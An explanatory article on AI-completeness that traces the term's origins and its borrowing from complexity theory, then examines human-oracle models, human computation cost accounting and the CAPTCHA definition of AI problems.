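# Classifying Tasks by Difficulty for Artificial General Intelligence and Human Oracles

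## What does it mean to say that a task requires general intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as playing chess, following a conversation, recognising a face or planning a journey. Fairly simple programs could do some of these tasks. Others remained unsolved for decades, and in the 1980s researchers began to call them "AI-complete", meaning that a machine able to do one of them would have human-level intelligence. Later researchers turned the label into formal classes of problems, using what people can solve as the measure.

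The claim that a task requires general intelligence relies on a distinction between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks, as a chess program does, while AGI matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Authors set different thresholds for AGI, so the claim that a task "requires AGI" is only as precise as the threshold its author has in mind.

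Researchers in the 1980s drew a similar distinction between "hard" and "soft" AI. *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery, 1988), a study of AI in political science written at MIT, described hard AI as the attempt to build a computer that passes the Turing test by convincing an unwitting person that they are dealing with a human. Soft AI was engineering with whatever tricks worked. Mallery thought this dichotomy was false and wanted something in between. The best-known product of soft AI was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules that engineers extracted from human specialists. By Mallery's count, such programs had between 300 and 15,000 rules. They worked in what he called microworlds, small parts of a field with clear boundaries, little change and nothing relevant left out. Outside its microworld, an expert system failed abruptly and could not recover, a weakness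 researchers called brittleness. Mallery thought the large challenge was to move from microworlds to systems that could learn to operate in everyday domains too complicated for anyone to write down. He also concluded that fairly simple programs could reproduce expert knowledge, while common sense remained almost inscrutable.

The set of tasks that machines cannot yet do is a poor guide to which tasks lie beyond narrow systems, because it keeps changing. In his encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Shapiro recalled SAINT, the first program to solve symbolic integration problems at the level of first-year calculus students. SAINT counted as AI at the time, but many people stopped counting such programs as AI once commercial software could do far more. Shapiro observed that a field that defines itself by what only people could do until recently keeps only its failures. The term "AI-complete"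 avoids this problem by comparing tasks with one another rather than with current machines. Researchers took the idea from complexity theory, and its appeal and its problems are hard to understand without some of that theory.

### Easy, hard and complete problems

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as they get larger. A "problem" here means an infinite family of questions of one form, usually with yes-or-no answers, and each question is an instance of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computational Complexity Theory* compares two problems about whole numbers. The first is whether two given numbers share a factor larger than 1. Euclid's method solves it with a series of divisions, never more than five times the base-10 logarithm of the larger number, which is at most 90 divisions for numbers of 60 binary digits. The second is whether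 a given number has a divisor below some limit. The simplest method tries every candidate in turn, which can take about 10^18 divisions for a number of 60 binary digits. Each additional binary digit adds a division or two to Euclid's method but doubles the number of divisions in the other search.

Euclid's method runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as n² or n³. The class P contains every problem for which such a method exists. The class NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. In the travelling salesman problem, for instance, the task is to decide, given a list of cities, the distance between each pair, and a distance limit, whether some round trip within the limit visits every city once. Finding such a trip may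 take an enormous search, but checking a proposed one takes little more than adding up its distances. Every problem in P also belongs to NP. Most complexity theorists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

Reductions make the theory useful despite that missing proof. A reduction is an efficient procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer, so a method for solving the second also solves the first.

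For example, suppose four towns A, B, C and D are joined only by the roads A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A. The Hamiltonian cycle problem asks whether a traveller can go round by road, visit every town exactly once and end at the start. This becomes a travelling salesman problem if we give each of the six pairs of towns a distance, 1 if a road joins them and 2 if not, and set the budget at 4. Four towns allow only three round trips, counting a trip and its reverse as one. The last column shows the effect of removing the road D–A, which raises the distance between D and A from 1 to 2.

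| Round trip | Length with all four roads | Length without the road D–A |
|---|---|---|
| A–B–C–D–A | 1+1+1+1 = 4 | 1+1+1+2 = 5 |
| A–B–D–C–A | 1+2+1+2 = 6 | 1+2+1+2 = 6 |
| A–C–B–D–A | 2+1+2+1 = 6 | 2+1+2+2 = 7 |

With all four roads, only the trip that keeps to the roads fits the budget. Without D–A, no trip fits, and the traveller can no longer make a round trip by road. The same method works for any number n of towns. A round trip has n legs of length at least 1, so it can meet a budget of n only if every leg is a road. The distance table has n(n−1)/2 entries, which is 6 for four towns and 4,950 for a hundred, and writing it doesn't require finding the route.

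Because the Hamiltonian cycle problem reduces to the travelling salesman problem, anyone who could solve the travelling salesman problem quickly could also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly. The travelling salesman problem is therefore at least as hard. The reduction doesn't show whether the Hamiltonian cycle problem is at least as hard as the travelling salesman problem.

AI researchers later borrowed the terms *hard* and *complete*. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Proving that a problem is NP-complete therefore means showing that all of the infinitely many problems in NP reduce to it. Cook in 1971 and Levin in 1973 independently did this for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. They proved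 that the computation behind any NP problem can be written as a formula that has such an assignment exactly when the answer is yes. After that, a single reduction from a problem already known to be NP-complete was enough for each new problem in NP. In 1972, Karp reduced satisfiability to the travelling salesman problem through a chain of five reductions, the last of which starts from a close relative of the problem worked through above.

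A problem can be NP-hard without being NP-complete. One example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a device could solve it. Given a formula, one could write a program that tries every assignment of true and false and stops only if one of them satisfies the formula, then use the device to determine whether that program stops. So the halting problem is at least as hard as satisfiability, and hence as everything in NP. But it is not in NP, because exhaustive search can solve any NP problem, and Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem.

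The imaginary device in that argument is an oracle, a component that answers every question of one kind. In the stricter kind of reduction, which the four towns illustrate, the procedure translates the original question into a single question for the oracle and returns the oracle's answer unchanged. A looser kind, the Turing reduction, lets a program consult the oracle many times and do its own calculations in between. Neither definition depends on how the oracle works, so it could be a person or a machine.

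### The coinage

Writers usually credit Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who worked at MIT in the 1980s, with coining "AI-complete", and they usually cite Mallery's 1988 study. The evidence is thin for such a common term. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, the 2012 paper that did most to formalise the idea, Roman Yampolskiy took the attribution from an online encyclopedia.

The term "AI-complete" was in print by March 1987, when Erik Mueller submitted a dissertation on daydreaming at the University of California, Los Angeles. The dissertation grew out of a program that Mueller and Dyer had described in *Towards a computational theory of human daydreaming*. The program stored past experiences and generated imagined scenarios from them. Mueller called daydreaming just one more AI-complete problem, which suggests that he expected his readers to know the term. He took it to mean that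 a solution to any one problem of artificial intelligence would solve all the others. This is very close to the meaning of NP-completeness, where a fast method for one complete problem yields a fast method for every problem in NP. Taken literally, Mueller's definition is too strong, because chess was a problem of artificial intelligence and a chess program cannot hold a conversation.

By 1991 the term "AI-complete" had entered the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang edited by Eric Raymond. The entry, which Yampolskiy reprints, lists the term as MIT and Stanford usage, formed by analogy with "NP-complete". It applies to problems that are "just too hard" because solving them "presupposes" a solution to the strong AI problem, the synthesis of human-level intelligence. The examples are human-level vision and natural language. According to the entry, all attempts so far had failed because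 of the amount of context and intelligence these problems seemed to need, even though both may look like self-contained modules. Later versions of the entry kept this wording and changed only the date in "so far (1991)", to 1993 in one version and 2003 in another.

These early users did not all mean the same thing. Mueller's version is that solving one such task would let us solve the rest, while the Jargon File's is that solving the task requires human-level intelligence. One can accept the second claim and doubt the first. Suppose that a machine needed general intelligence to see as well as a person does, but that its only output was a list of the objects in front of it. We could not use that intelligence to draft a contract unless we had a reduction, which is an efficient way to encode the drafting task as a picture and read the draft off the machine's answer. The distinction between the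 two claims follows from the definition of a reduction, but neither Mueller nor the Jargon File draws it.

Everyday usage has further blurred the terms borrowed from complexity theory. *AI-Complete*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum by Alex_Altair and Costanza R, calls a problem "AI-complete or AI-hard" if solving it is equivalent to creating AGI, as though the two terms were synonyms. In complexity theory, a problem that is hard for a class is complete only if it also belongs to that class. The halting problem is NP-hard but not in NP, so it is not NP-complete.

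### Shapiro's four areas

Stuart Shapiro made the fullest early case that particular tasks require general intelligence, in the second edition of the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* (1992), which he edited. He called an area of research AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. Yampolskiy quotes four such areas from that edition, with Shapiro's reason for each, and Shapiro's later revision of the article repeats them almost word for word.

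Natural language understanding has the best argument for requiring general intelligence. Its aim is a program that uses a human language as competently as a native speaker. People have written down, or could write down, virtually all human knowledge in some language, and research had shown that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge. Shapiro therefore concluded that "a complete natural language system will also be a complete intelligent system."

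The premises contain half of a reduction. If people can state any problem in words, then any problem can go to the language system as a question. The other half, an argument that a system which understands the question can also answer it, is missing. A native speaker can easily understand a request for the prime factors of a 400-digit number, but there are numbers of that size that no one could factor with all the computers now available. Excluding such cases because people cannot solve them either would narrow "every problem" to "every problem that people can solve", a restriction Shapiro does not state.

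His case for problem solving is that any area of AI consists of problems to solve, so all of AI "may be seen as involving" problem solving and search. This is true but uninformative, because the description is broad enough to cover every task. It also doesn't indicate how much computation a task requires. For example, the travelling salesman problem can be described as a search through all possible round trips. That description is equally accurate for four cities, which have three possible round trips, and for a thousand cities, which have too many for any computer to list.

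Knowledge representation and reasoning is the study of how to store knowledge in explicit symbols and derive more knowledge from it. Shapiro says that the two together "can be seen to be both necessary and sufficient" for general intelligence. He gives no argument that they are sufficient. The claim that they are necessary seems to conflict with another part of his revised article, where he describes a "subsymbolic" school of AI whose key assumption is that intelligent behaviour does not need meaningful symbols. If that school is right, a generally intelligent machine might contain no explicit knowledge representation. Shapiro reports the assumption but does not apply it to his list.

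Shapiro wrote that if we take "interpreting" an image broadly enough, general intelligence may be needed to do it, and correct interpretation implies general intelligence. This argument is plausible if interpreting a photograph means explaining why the people in it look embarrassed, but not if it means only naming the objects in it. The revised article also suggests a much better argument, because it counts a printed page of text among the scenes that a vision system may have to interpret. Text is easy to print, so a vision system that could interpret a page well enough to answer the questions on it would also serve as a system for understanding written language. This is a real reduction from language to vision, of the same type as the one from roads to distances, though Shapiro does not develop it. It would show only that vision in this broad sense is at least as hard as written language,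 so we would still need to show that written language requires general intelligence.

The revised article also calls learning and robotics AI-complete, and its argument for robotics shows how easy it is to get the direction of a reduction backwards. Shapiro wrote that intelligent robots must cope with new circumstances, which requires them to solve problems and to learn, and "thus" robotics is AI-complete. But if a robot builder needs a good problem solver and a good learner, then robotics reduces to problem solving and learning (along with some mechanics). To prove completeness, one would have to show the reverse, that an intelligent robot could be used to build a general problem solver.

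Shapiro's list is still defensible, since he was surveying a field and claimed no theorems. He observes, in effect, that each area, done properly, draws on broad knowledge of the world, and Mallery's brittle expert systems are decent evidence for that. But failure at one AI task isn't necessarily evidence about the others, as it is for the NP-complete problems. People believe those problems have no fast solution partly because attempts to find one have failed, and since the problems reduce to one another, every failed attempt at one counts against all of them. Without reductions between vision and language, decades of failure at vision were evidence only about vision, and a later success at one task need not imply anything about the next.

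### Where the analogy gives out

Reductions between such tasks are scarce, and more effort would not have changed this, because a reduction requires two well-defined sets. An instance must belong to the first exactly when its translation belongs to the second. In the travelling salesman problem, the cities, distances and budget determine whether the answer is yes or no, even if nobody ever finds it, but "understand English" determines no such set. Shapiro made this point elsewhere in the revised article, when discussing why so many AI programs do not qualify as algorithms. An algorithm has to give the correct answer for every instance, and for some problems nobody can say what the correct answer is. He gave the example of natural language, writing that we have no well-defined criteria for whether a *person* understands a language, so there can be none for programs. The article thus describes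 natural language as both equivalent to the whole of AI and not well defined, and a problem without a definition cannot be complete for anything in the technical sense.

The word "hard" also changed meaning between complexity theory and AI. Complexity theory measures how much time or memory the best method needs, whereas the early users of "AI-complete" were mostly complaining that they had no method. A student could write a correct program for any NP-complete problem in an afternoon, but it would be too slow on large inputs. People understand a sentence about as fast as they hear it, so the work evidently does not grow out of control with length, yet nobody in 1991 knew how to write a program that understood language.

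Researchers who wanted a formal theory therefore needed another way to define the correct answers, and they used humans, who everybody agreed could do the tasks. In Yampolskiy's version, a problem is an "AI problem" if a human oracle (a person or group of people acting as the component that answers) can solve it, and an AI problem is AI-complete if every other AI problem reduces to it. With this definition, nobody has to specify what understanding is, only what a person would answer, so which problems count depends on the person chosen.

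## What is a human oracle, and which people does it stand for?

Businesses were building people into computer programs before researchers had a theory of human oracles. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where programs can post small jobs, such as describing a photograph, and people do them for small payments. Amazon called this "artificial artificial intelligence". Yampolskiy gives other examples. Cyphermint, a cheque-cashing company, had workers compare a snapshot of each customer with the picture on file, and he reports that they were more accurate than any biometric system. Volunteers for Distributed Proofreaders correct the errors that text-recognition software leaves in scanned books. In interactive evolutionary computation, an algorithm generates candidates and a person scores them for beauty or taste, because nobody has a formula for either. Spammers paid workers in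 developing countries to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out.

A program can call on people through an ordinary function. Gingold, Shamir and Cohen-Or (2012), in *Micro Perceptual Human Computation for Visual Tasks*, show a function that takes an image and a list of points in it and returns the direction the surface faces at each point. People supply the answers, which the rest of the program receives as a list of numbers. Gingold and colleagues trace the term "human computation" to the 2005 doctoral thesis of Luis von Ahn, who proposed to treat "human brains as processors in a distributed system".

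In *Human Computation*, Law and von Ahn define the field as the use of human intelligence on computational problems beyond the scope of existing AI algorithms. Which problems qualify therefore changes as the algorithms improve, as happened with von Ahn's ESP Game. He designed the game because labelling images was too hard for machines. Two strangers see the same picture and type words until they agree on one, which becomes a label for the picture. According to a technical report by Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic, which The Noisy Channel highlighted in *Rethinking the ESP Game* (2008), a machine can take over once people have supplied some initial labels.

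### The human-assisted Turing machine

Eyal Amir, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, wanted a theory for comparing the hard problems of AI. *Hard Problems for Artificial Intelligence, Easy Problems for Humans*, the university's summary of his project, uses a picture of a chair as an example. A person can see at once whether the chair is standing on the ground or hanging in the air, but AI programs struggled with such questions. Researchers had tried to split these problems into parts and solve each part separately. Amir thought this missed the underlying computational difficulty. He proposed including a person in the standard model of computation and comparing problems by the effort they require from the person and from the computer.

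He and Dafna Shahaf did this in *Towards a Theory of AI Completeness* (2007). The standard model is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following fixed rules. A human-assisted Turing machine can also write a question for a human oracle, receive the answer and continue computing.

The questions have a yes-or-no form. Complexity theorists use the word "language" for any set of strings of symbols, so the image files that show a chair form a language, and so do the English sentences that make sense. To decide a language is to say, for any string, whether it belongs to the set. A human oracle is then a list of languages that a person can decide. Shahaf and Amir described four versions, which Yampolskiy restates:

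- The constant-time oracle is just a list of languages L. The person answers every question correctly and always in the same time.
- The timed oracle is a list of pairs ⟨L, f⟩. The person needs f(n) units of time to answer a question of n symbols.
- The fallible oracle is a list of pairs ⟨L, p⟩, where p is the probability that the person's answer is correct.
- The paid oracle is a list of pairs ⟨L, u⟩, where u is a utility function that represents the effect of reward on performance.

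The constant-time oracle is the simplest to reason about, but it gives absurd results on long inputs. It can tell whether a story's narrator is lying as quickly for a novel as for a paragraph, so any yes-or-no problem on the list takes one question, however long the input. The timed oracle avoids this because f(n) is at least proportional to n if people read at a steady speed.

Time also affects what belongs on the list. Crouser, Ottley and Chang (2013), in *Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems*, point out that a person with enough paper and pencils could carry out any process that a machine can, by writing out the contents of each register and doing every operation by hand. Without a time limit, then, the list would include every problem that a computer can solve. A very short limit would exclude some of the achievements people most admire. When others were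 proposing tests of machine intelligence on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2007) observed, in a message titled *AI-completeness*, that great novels and first-rate mathematics take years.

The probability p in the fallible oracle is hard to interpret because the same value can describe different patterns of error. If several people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, and a majority of five with probability 0.942. But if a person is right 80% of the time because they always get the same fifth of the questions wrong, asking them again doesn't help. Voting also reduces accuracy when most people are more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

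The paid oracle is the most realistic of the four for a system such as Mechanical Turk. Under this oracle, whether people can do a task depends partly on how much they are paid. For example, a worker who rushes through photographs for a cent each may take more care for ten cents.

### Counting human and machine work

Shahaf and Amir gave the cost of solving a problem with such a machine as a pair, ⟨human cost, machine cost⟩. Both costs use the standard notation for growth. O(n) means that the work grows at most in proportion to the size n of the task, O(n²) at most in proportion to its square, and O(1) that it stays below a fixed limit however large the task becomes. They gave these pairs for some familiar tasks:

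| Task | Human cost | Machine cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising printed text | O(1) | polynomial in n |
| Turing test of n sentences, person remembers the conversation | O(n) | O(n) |
| Turing test, machine resends the history each time | O(n) | O(n²) |
| Turing test, machine resends the history and the person needs time to read it | O(n²) | O(n²) |
| ESP Game | O(n) | O(n) |
| Image classification, person labels every image | O(n) | O(n) |
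| Image classification, machine sorts the images first | O(log n) | O(n log n) |

Recognizing printed text can take a fixed amount of human work, however long the book, because an alphabet has a fixed number of characters. A person can identify one example of each character, and the machine can then match the rest. In the ESP Game, human and machine work could both grow in proportion to n. If each player types up to n words, the machine can index them and look up each new word in about one step.

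The three Turing-test entries depend on whether the person has a memory. Suppose a machine takes the test by forwarding each of the judge's sentences to a person and relaying the reply, and the conversation is 20 sentences long. If the person remembers the conversation, the machine sends each sentence once, 20 in all. If the person forgets everything between questions, or a different worker answers each time, the machine has to resend the whole conversation so far with each new sentence, for a total of 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 sentences. For n sentences the total is n(n+1)/2, so the machine does O(n²) work.

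The time a person needs for those 210 sentences depends on the oracle. A constant-time oracle still answers only 20 questions, so the human time remains O(n). A timed oracle that reads at a steady speed must read all 210 sentences, so the human time is also O(n²). A conversation ten times as long, with 200 sentences, requires reading 20,100 sentences, almost 96 times as many.

Crouser and colleagues worked through a version of the classification example in their 2013 chapter. In their version, each of n images has a known brightness x, and the correct label is 1 ("day") if x is above some threshold w and 0 ("night") otherwise. The machine is not given w, but a person can label any image correctly. A machine working alone could sort the images by brightness and pick a threshold at random. If both labels occur in the set, it is guaranteed to label only the darkest and the brightest image correctly.

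The person could instead label every image. At five seconds per label, a thousand images take 83 minutes, while a computer sorts a thousand numbers in a tiny fraction of a second. The usual standard still ranks labeling as faster, because its O(n) steps grow more slowly than the O(n log n) steps a machine needs for sorting. Combining the two methods is much better. The machine sorts the images by brightness, and the person labels the middle one. If the label is "day", every brighter image is also "day", and if it is "night", every darker image is also "night". Either way, half of the images now have labels, and the person labels the middle of the remaining half next. Ten answers are enough to label a thousand images this way, which takes 50 seconds.

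The saving depends on the machine having a number by which to order the images, and on the person answering correctly. Suppose each answer is correct with probability 0.9. If the person labels all thousand images, about 900 labels will be correct. If the machine asks only ten questions, the chance that all ten answers are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and an early wrong answer can put hundreds of images in the wrong class. If five people vote on each question and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten majorities are correct rises to about 92%. This requires 50 answers, which is still a twentieth of the labour of labelling every image, but a pair worked out for a perfect oracle would not show that the extra answers are needed.

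The table is a poor guide to how much intelligence a task requires. The ESP Game has the same pair as a Turing test with a person who remembers the conversation, although suggesting words for a picture is much easier than discussing any subject a judge might choose. The pairs measure how fast the demand for human help grows, and even a small amount of help may be extremely hard to replace.

### Applying the measure to working systems

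Later work used the same kind of accounting to design systems that people and machines operate together. In *Toward Theoretical Measures for Systems Involving Human Computation*, Crouser (2013) complained that researchers chose problems for such systems by intuition and current trends, and so risked choosing problems that a person or a machine could solve better alone. In *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation*, Crouser, Hescott and Chang (2014) introduced the Human Oracle Model, a way to measure human work as part of an algorithm. They used it to compare several well-known human computation systems and made a preliminary map of the kinds of system it could describe.

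This model measures human effort by the number of questions the algorithm sends to the oracle. Crouser, Franklin and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Theoretical Techniques for Measuring the Use of Human Effort*, refined it by assigning each kind of question its own amount of effort, and applied it to software for cybersecurity analysts. They surveyed 71 papers from a conference on the subject. The main contribution of 45 of them was a system, and most of these systems were for either monitoring or triage. In monitoring systems the person confirms or rejects what the machine has flagged, and in triage systems the person also decides what to do about it.

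Suppose an analyst has to check 1,000 samples of network traffic for signs of an attack, at a cost of C per check. Without help, the pair is ⟨1,000C, 0⟩. If a filter first discards 90% of the samples, at a small cost F per sample examined, the pair becomes ⟨100C, 1,000F⟩. The filter is worthwhile when F is much smaller than C, provided that it discards only samples that are clearly harmless. If it also discards a real attack, the human cost falls slightly, and the pair does not show the mistake.

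Their triage formula shows how much of an analyst's time false alarms take. Suppose the machine raises an alert on 50 of the 1,000 samples, and 40 of the alerts are false. The analyst needs one minute to tell whether an alert is false, and must then inspect ten data streams for each genuine alert, at two minutes per stream. Checking the alerts takes 50 minutes and inspecting the streams takes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 minutes, for a total of 250. A perfect alarm would save only 40 of those minutes, so an engineer who wanted to reduce the analyst's workload would do better to speed up stream inspection than to eliminate false alarms.

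The treatment of searching is less successful, because Crouser and colleagues' formula for it cannot be right as printed. A person who needs q useful documents, from a collection in which a proportion P are useful, has to read roughly q/P documents. To find ten when one in twenty is useful, they would read about 200. The formula divides the cost of deciding whether the search is complete by P and multiplies the result by the cost of judging one document, but the product of two costs is not a cost. A corrected formula would add the cost of judging about q/P documents to the cost of checking, after each useful one, whether the search can stop.

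Crouser and colleagues also describe the complexity of a problem as the minimum human and machine work over all correct algorithms. The image example shows why there may be no single minimum. Sorting first reduces the person's work from O(n) to O(log n) but raises the machine's from O(n) to O(n log n), so neither method minimizes both. Choosing between them requires deciding how much computer time is worth an hour of a person's time. The theory doesn't set that exchange rate, which changes as computers get cheaper.

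Crouser and colleagues acknowledge that the model has a more serious limitation. It counts how many times a person works but cannot measure how hard. Two monitoring systems are easy to compare if people answer the same kind of question in both. But if people spot a chair in one system and interpret a contract in the other, the number of questions can't be used to compare them, because nobody knows how to measure the work a brain does on each. Crouser and colleagues hoped to estimate some of this effort and had begun an experiment on Mechanical Turk, with a target of 1,000 participants. Even good estimates would not capture every way in which people work with machines. For example, their 2013 chapter describes a person who wants more information before answering, but an oracle cannot ask questions.

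### All human minds, or the average one

Each of these oracles is a list of what "a person" can do. Because people differ enormously, Yampolskiy defines two oracles for humanity as a whole. HumanBest can compute anything that the union of all human minds can, so it has every cognitive ability that any human has. HumanAverage returns the average decision of all human minds on a problem, as the number of minds goes to infinity. Both take a string of symbols as input and return another string, which can encode a sentence, a picture or anything else, not just a yes or a no. Since many AI problems have no single correct answer, Yampolskiy adds that an aggregate of the kind James Surowiecki described in *The Wisdom of Crowds* could replace the simple average where it suits the problem better.

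The choice matters even with three people and four yes-or-no problems. Suppose A can solve problems 1 and 2, B can solve 2 and 3, C can solve 2 and 4, and anyone who cannot solve a problem gives the wrong answer. The union solves all four, because at least one person can solve each problem. The mean person solves two. A majority vote solves only one, because problem 2 is the only problem that more than one person gets right.

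HumanAverage therefore differs from an average human, because it averages people's answers rather than their scores. On a yes-or-no question, the average answer amounts to the majority's. In the example, this makes HumanAverage worse than every one of its members, but it can also be better. If C solved problems 1 and 3 instead of 2 and 4, each person would still solve two problems, but the majority would be right on problems 1, 2 and 3. HumanAverage's score also depends heavily on what people do when they are stuck. In the original example, if they abstain instead of guessing, only people who know the answer vote, and HumanAverage solves all four problems.

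Averaging works for only some kinds of answers. If three people estimate the weight of an ox, their mean estimate is a good answer, but there is no mean of three translations of a poem. Somebody has to choose one or merge them, and choosing well may take as much skill as translating. The rule for combining answers can therefore contain some of the intelligence that the oracle is supposed to supply.

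HumanBest has a similar difficulty. On problem 1, it returns A's answer rather than the one B and C agree on. By definition, its answer always comes from someone who can solve the problem, but an organisation building HumanBest from real people would need a way to find that person. This is easy when answers are easy to check, as with a proposed round trip in the travelling salesman problem, but much harder when two experts disagree about the meaning of a law.

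The definition also has to exclude luck. If eight billion people tossed coins to answer 30 yes-or-no questions, about seven of them would get every answer right. So "someone can solve it" must mean that someone solves the problem reliably across its many instances.

The definition is also ambiguous about teams. If a chemistry question is written in a language that no chemist can read, no single person can answer it, but a translator and a chemist can answer it together. Yampolskiy's "union of all human minds" could mean a collection of individual abilities, which would not cover this question, or a collective that works as one, which would. Under the first reading, a program could still solve the problem by asking HumanBest for a translation and then asking it the translated question. The problem would then be what Yampolskiy calls AI-easy, roughly one that becomes easy with a human oracle's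 help, but it would not be on the oracle's own list of problems. Much of what people achieve, from building aircraft to running hospitals, requires teamwork, so the ambiguity affects a large class of tasks.

### How much help the oracle may have

Human oracles need some help from computers. The binary string that encodes a video is meaningless to a person, but a program can play the video, and then almost anyone can say what happens in it. Yampolskiy therefore lets the oracle use computers, but only to convert inputs and outputs, because a person with a computer, and perhaps an internet connection, is more capable than a person without one. If the oracle could use all the computer's abilities, it would be "Computer Complete" as well as AI-complete, meaning its list would include everything computers can do.

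The limit on outside help preserves the contrast between people and machines that the theory is meant to study. Without it, multiplying two 400-digit numbers would count as a human ability, because a person can use a calculator. A person could even get help from an AI system, and a test of whether that system matched people would then compare it with an oracle that included the system itself.

It is not obvious where conversion ends. Software that transcribes speech or translates Japanese into English changes the format of the input, but speech understanding and machine translation are both on Yampolskiy's list of tasks that are probably AI-complete. Even simple changes of format can make people more capable. Crouser and colleagues mention Anscombe's quartet, four small sets of numbers whose averages and correlations are almost identical. A reader who studies the columns of figures will probably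 notice nothing, while graphs show that one set follows a curve and another contains a single outlier. A program that draws the graphs only converts the input, but it can enable the oracle to solve a problem.

A full definition of a human oracle has to specify who the person is, which tools they may use and for how long. Yampolskiy describes unaided human intelligence as incapable of computations that involve large numbers or a lot of memory, but a patient person with pencil and paper can do both kinds, since they can simulate a machine by hand.

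### Setting the bar

HumanBest may be a reasonable measure of what humanity can do, but it is a strange test of human-level intelligence in a single mind, because every person who has ever lived would fail it. HumanBest plays chess as well as the world champion, speaks every language that anyone speaks, and diagnoses each disease as well as the best specialist in it. A machine could fall short of it in thousands of fields and still have a wider range of abilities than any individual.

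The natural objection to averaging over all human minds is that it excludes expert work. Most people cannot read an X-ray, prove a new theorem or write a working compiler, so the typical answer to such a request would be useless. Skilled work is a large part of what people want from AI, and under a measure that leaves it out, a machine would qualify as human-level before it could do most professional jobs. The average even excludes skills that seem ordinary. Most people alive do not speak English, so most would fail a test of English comprehension. Natural language understanding, the best candidate on Shapiro's list of AI-complete areas, would then not be human-solvable in any particular language, since no language is spoken by a majority of the world's population.

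One option is to average over people with the relevant training, so that native speakers set the standard for understanding a language and radiologists set it for reading X-rays. This is closer to what people usually mean by human-level performance on a task. But it depends on who counts as trained, and a stricter definition moves the standard towards HumanBest. The standard is also still a composite of many people, because nobody is at once an average radiologist, an average Basque speaker and an average plumber. The objection about individuals therefore still applies, in a weaker form, to claims about general intelligence, though not to claims about a single task.

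Another possible standard is the breadth of one ordinary person. In the example with four problems, a machine would then need to solve two, as each of the three people does. But A, B and C solve different pairs, so the standard would have to specify one pair or accept any of them. If it accepts any of them, two machines could both be human-level even though problem 2 is the only one they both solve. The same is true of people, so this standard is probably the fairest to a single mind, but it does not produce the single list of human-solvable problems that a complexity class requires.

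The list also determines which problems can be AI-complete. With a majority vote, the list in the example contains only problem 2, which is therefore complete because no other problem has to reduce to it. With the union, the list contains all four problems, and problem 2 is complete only if problems 1, 3 and 4 reduce to it. Problem 1 can be complete only under the union, because the majority vote leaves it off the list.

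## How do the formal taxonomies sort tasks into classes?

Three schemes published between 2003 and 2012 try to show which of the problems that people can solve are hard for machines, and how the hard ones relate to one another. The first classifies tasks relative to the programs that exist at the time, the second by the intelligence needed to do them, and the third relative to all the other tasks that people can do. The schemes use similar words for very different classes, so the exact definitions matter.

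### Problems that no current program solves

The earliest scheme came from computer security. In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted for their own universities thousands of times. Each university received more than 21,000 votes, and no other school reached 1,000. A fair poll needed a test that people could pass but programs could not. In 2003 von Ahn, Blum and colleagues set out to define such tests precisely in *CAPTCHA*, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

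Their method came from cryptography. Nobody has proved that factoring very large numbers is slow, so cryptographers assume it, and then prove that anyone who broke a given code could also factor such numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted to assume that some AI problem was beyond existing programs, and to prove that any program that passed their test would solve that problem. For this they needed a definition of an AI problem. Theirs is a triple (S, D, f):

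- S is the set of instances, such as all the pictures of distorted words that a website might show.
- D is a probability distribution over S, which fixes how often each picture comes up.
- f is the function that gives the correct answer to each instance, in this case the word in the picture.

The definition also requires that, for a chosen accuracy δ, some fraction of the population can answer correctly with probability greater than δ when the instances are drawn from D. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it takes at most τ units of time on any instance and answers correctly with probability at least δ. A problem is (δ, τ)-solved if it has such a program. It is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and the AI community agrees that one is hard to find.

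A task can therefore be solved at one accuracy and hard at another. Yahoo used a test of distorted words that von Ahn and colleagues had designed. By the time the group published its definitions, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that passed the test with probability of about 0.8. The problem was then solved for δ = 0.8 and the time that program needed, but it may still have been hard for δ = 0.95. A problem can also be neither solved nor hard, if nobody has written a program for it but every expert thinks doing so would take a weekend.

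The function f deals with Shapiro's complaint that nobody can specify the right answers in natural language. A website starts with a word and distorts it, so it has the answer before anyone sees the question. But this works only where making a question along with its answer is easier than answering it. Von Ahn and colleagues concluded that a test in which the user judges whether a paragraph makes sense would not work, because programs were about as good at recognising sensible paragraphs as at writing them. They also ruled out using a secret book of good paragraphs, because someone who got hold of the book could pass without any advance in AI.

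The condition about people can be met by any fraction of them above zero, and they may take as long as they like, even if they would have to live for hundreds of years. But each person counted must be right on more than δ of the instances. Suppose only two people can read any of a set of pictures, and one can read only the first half and the other only the second half. Each scores 0.5, so with δ = 0.6 the set is not an AI problem, although Yampolskiy's HumanBest, which has every ability that any human has, would read all of it.

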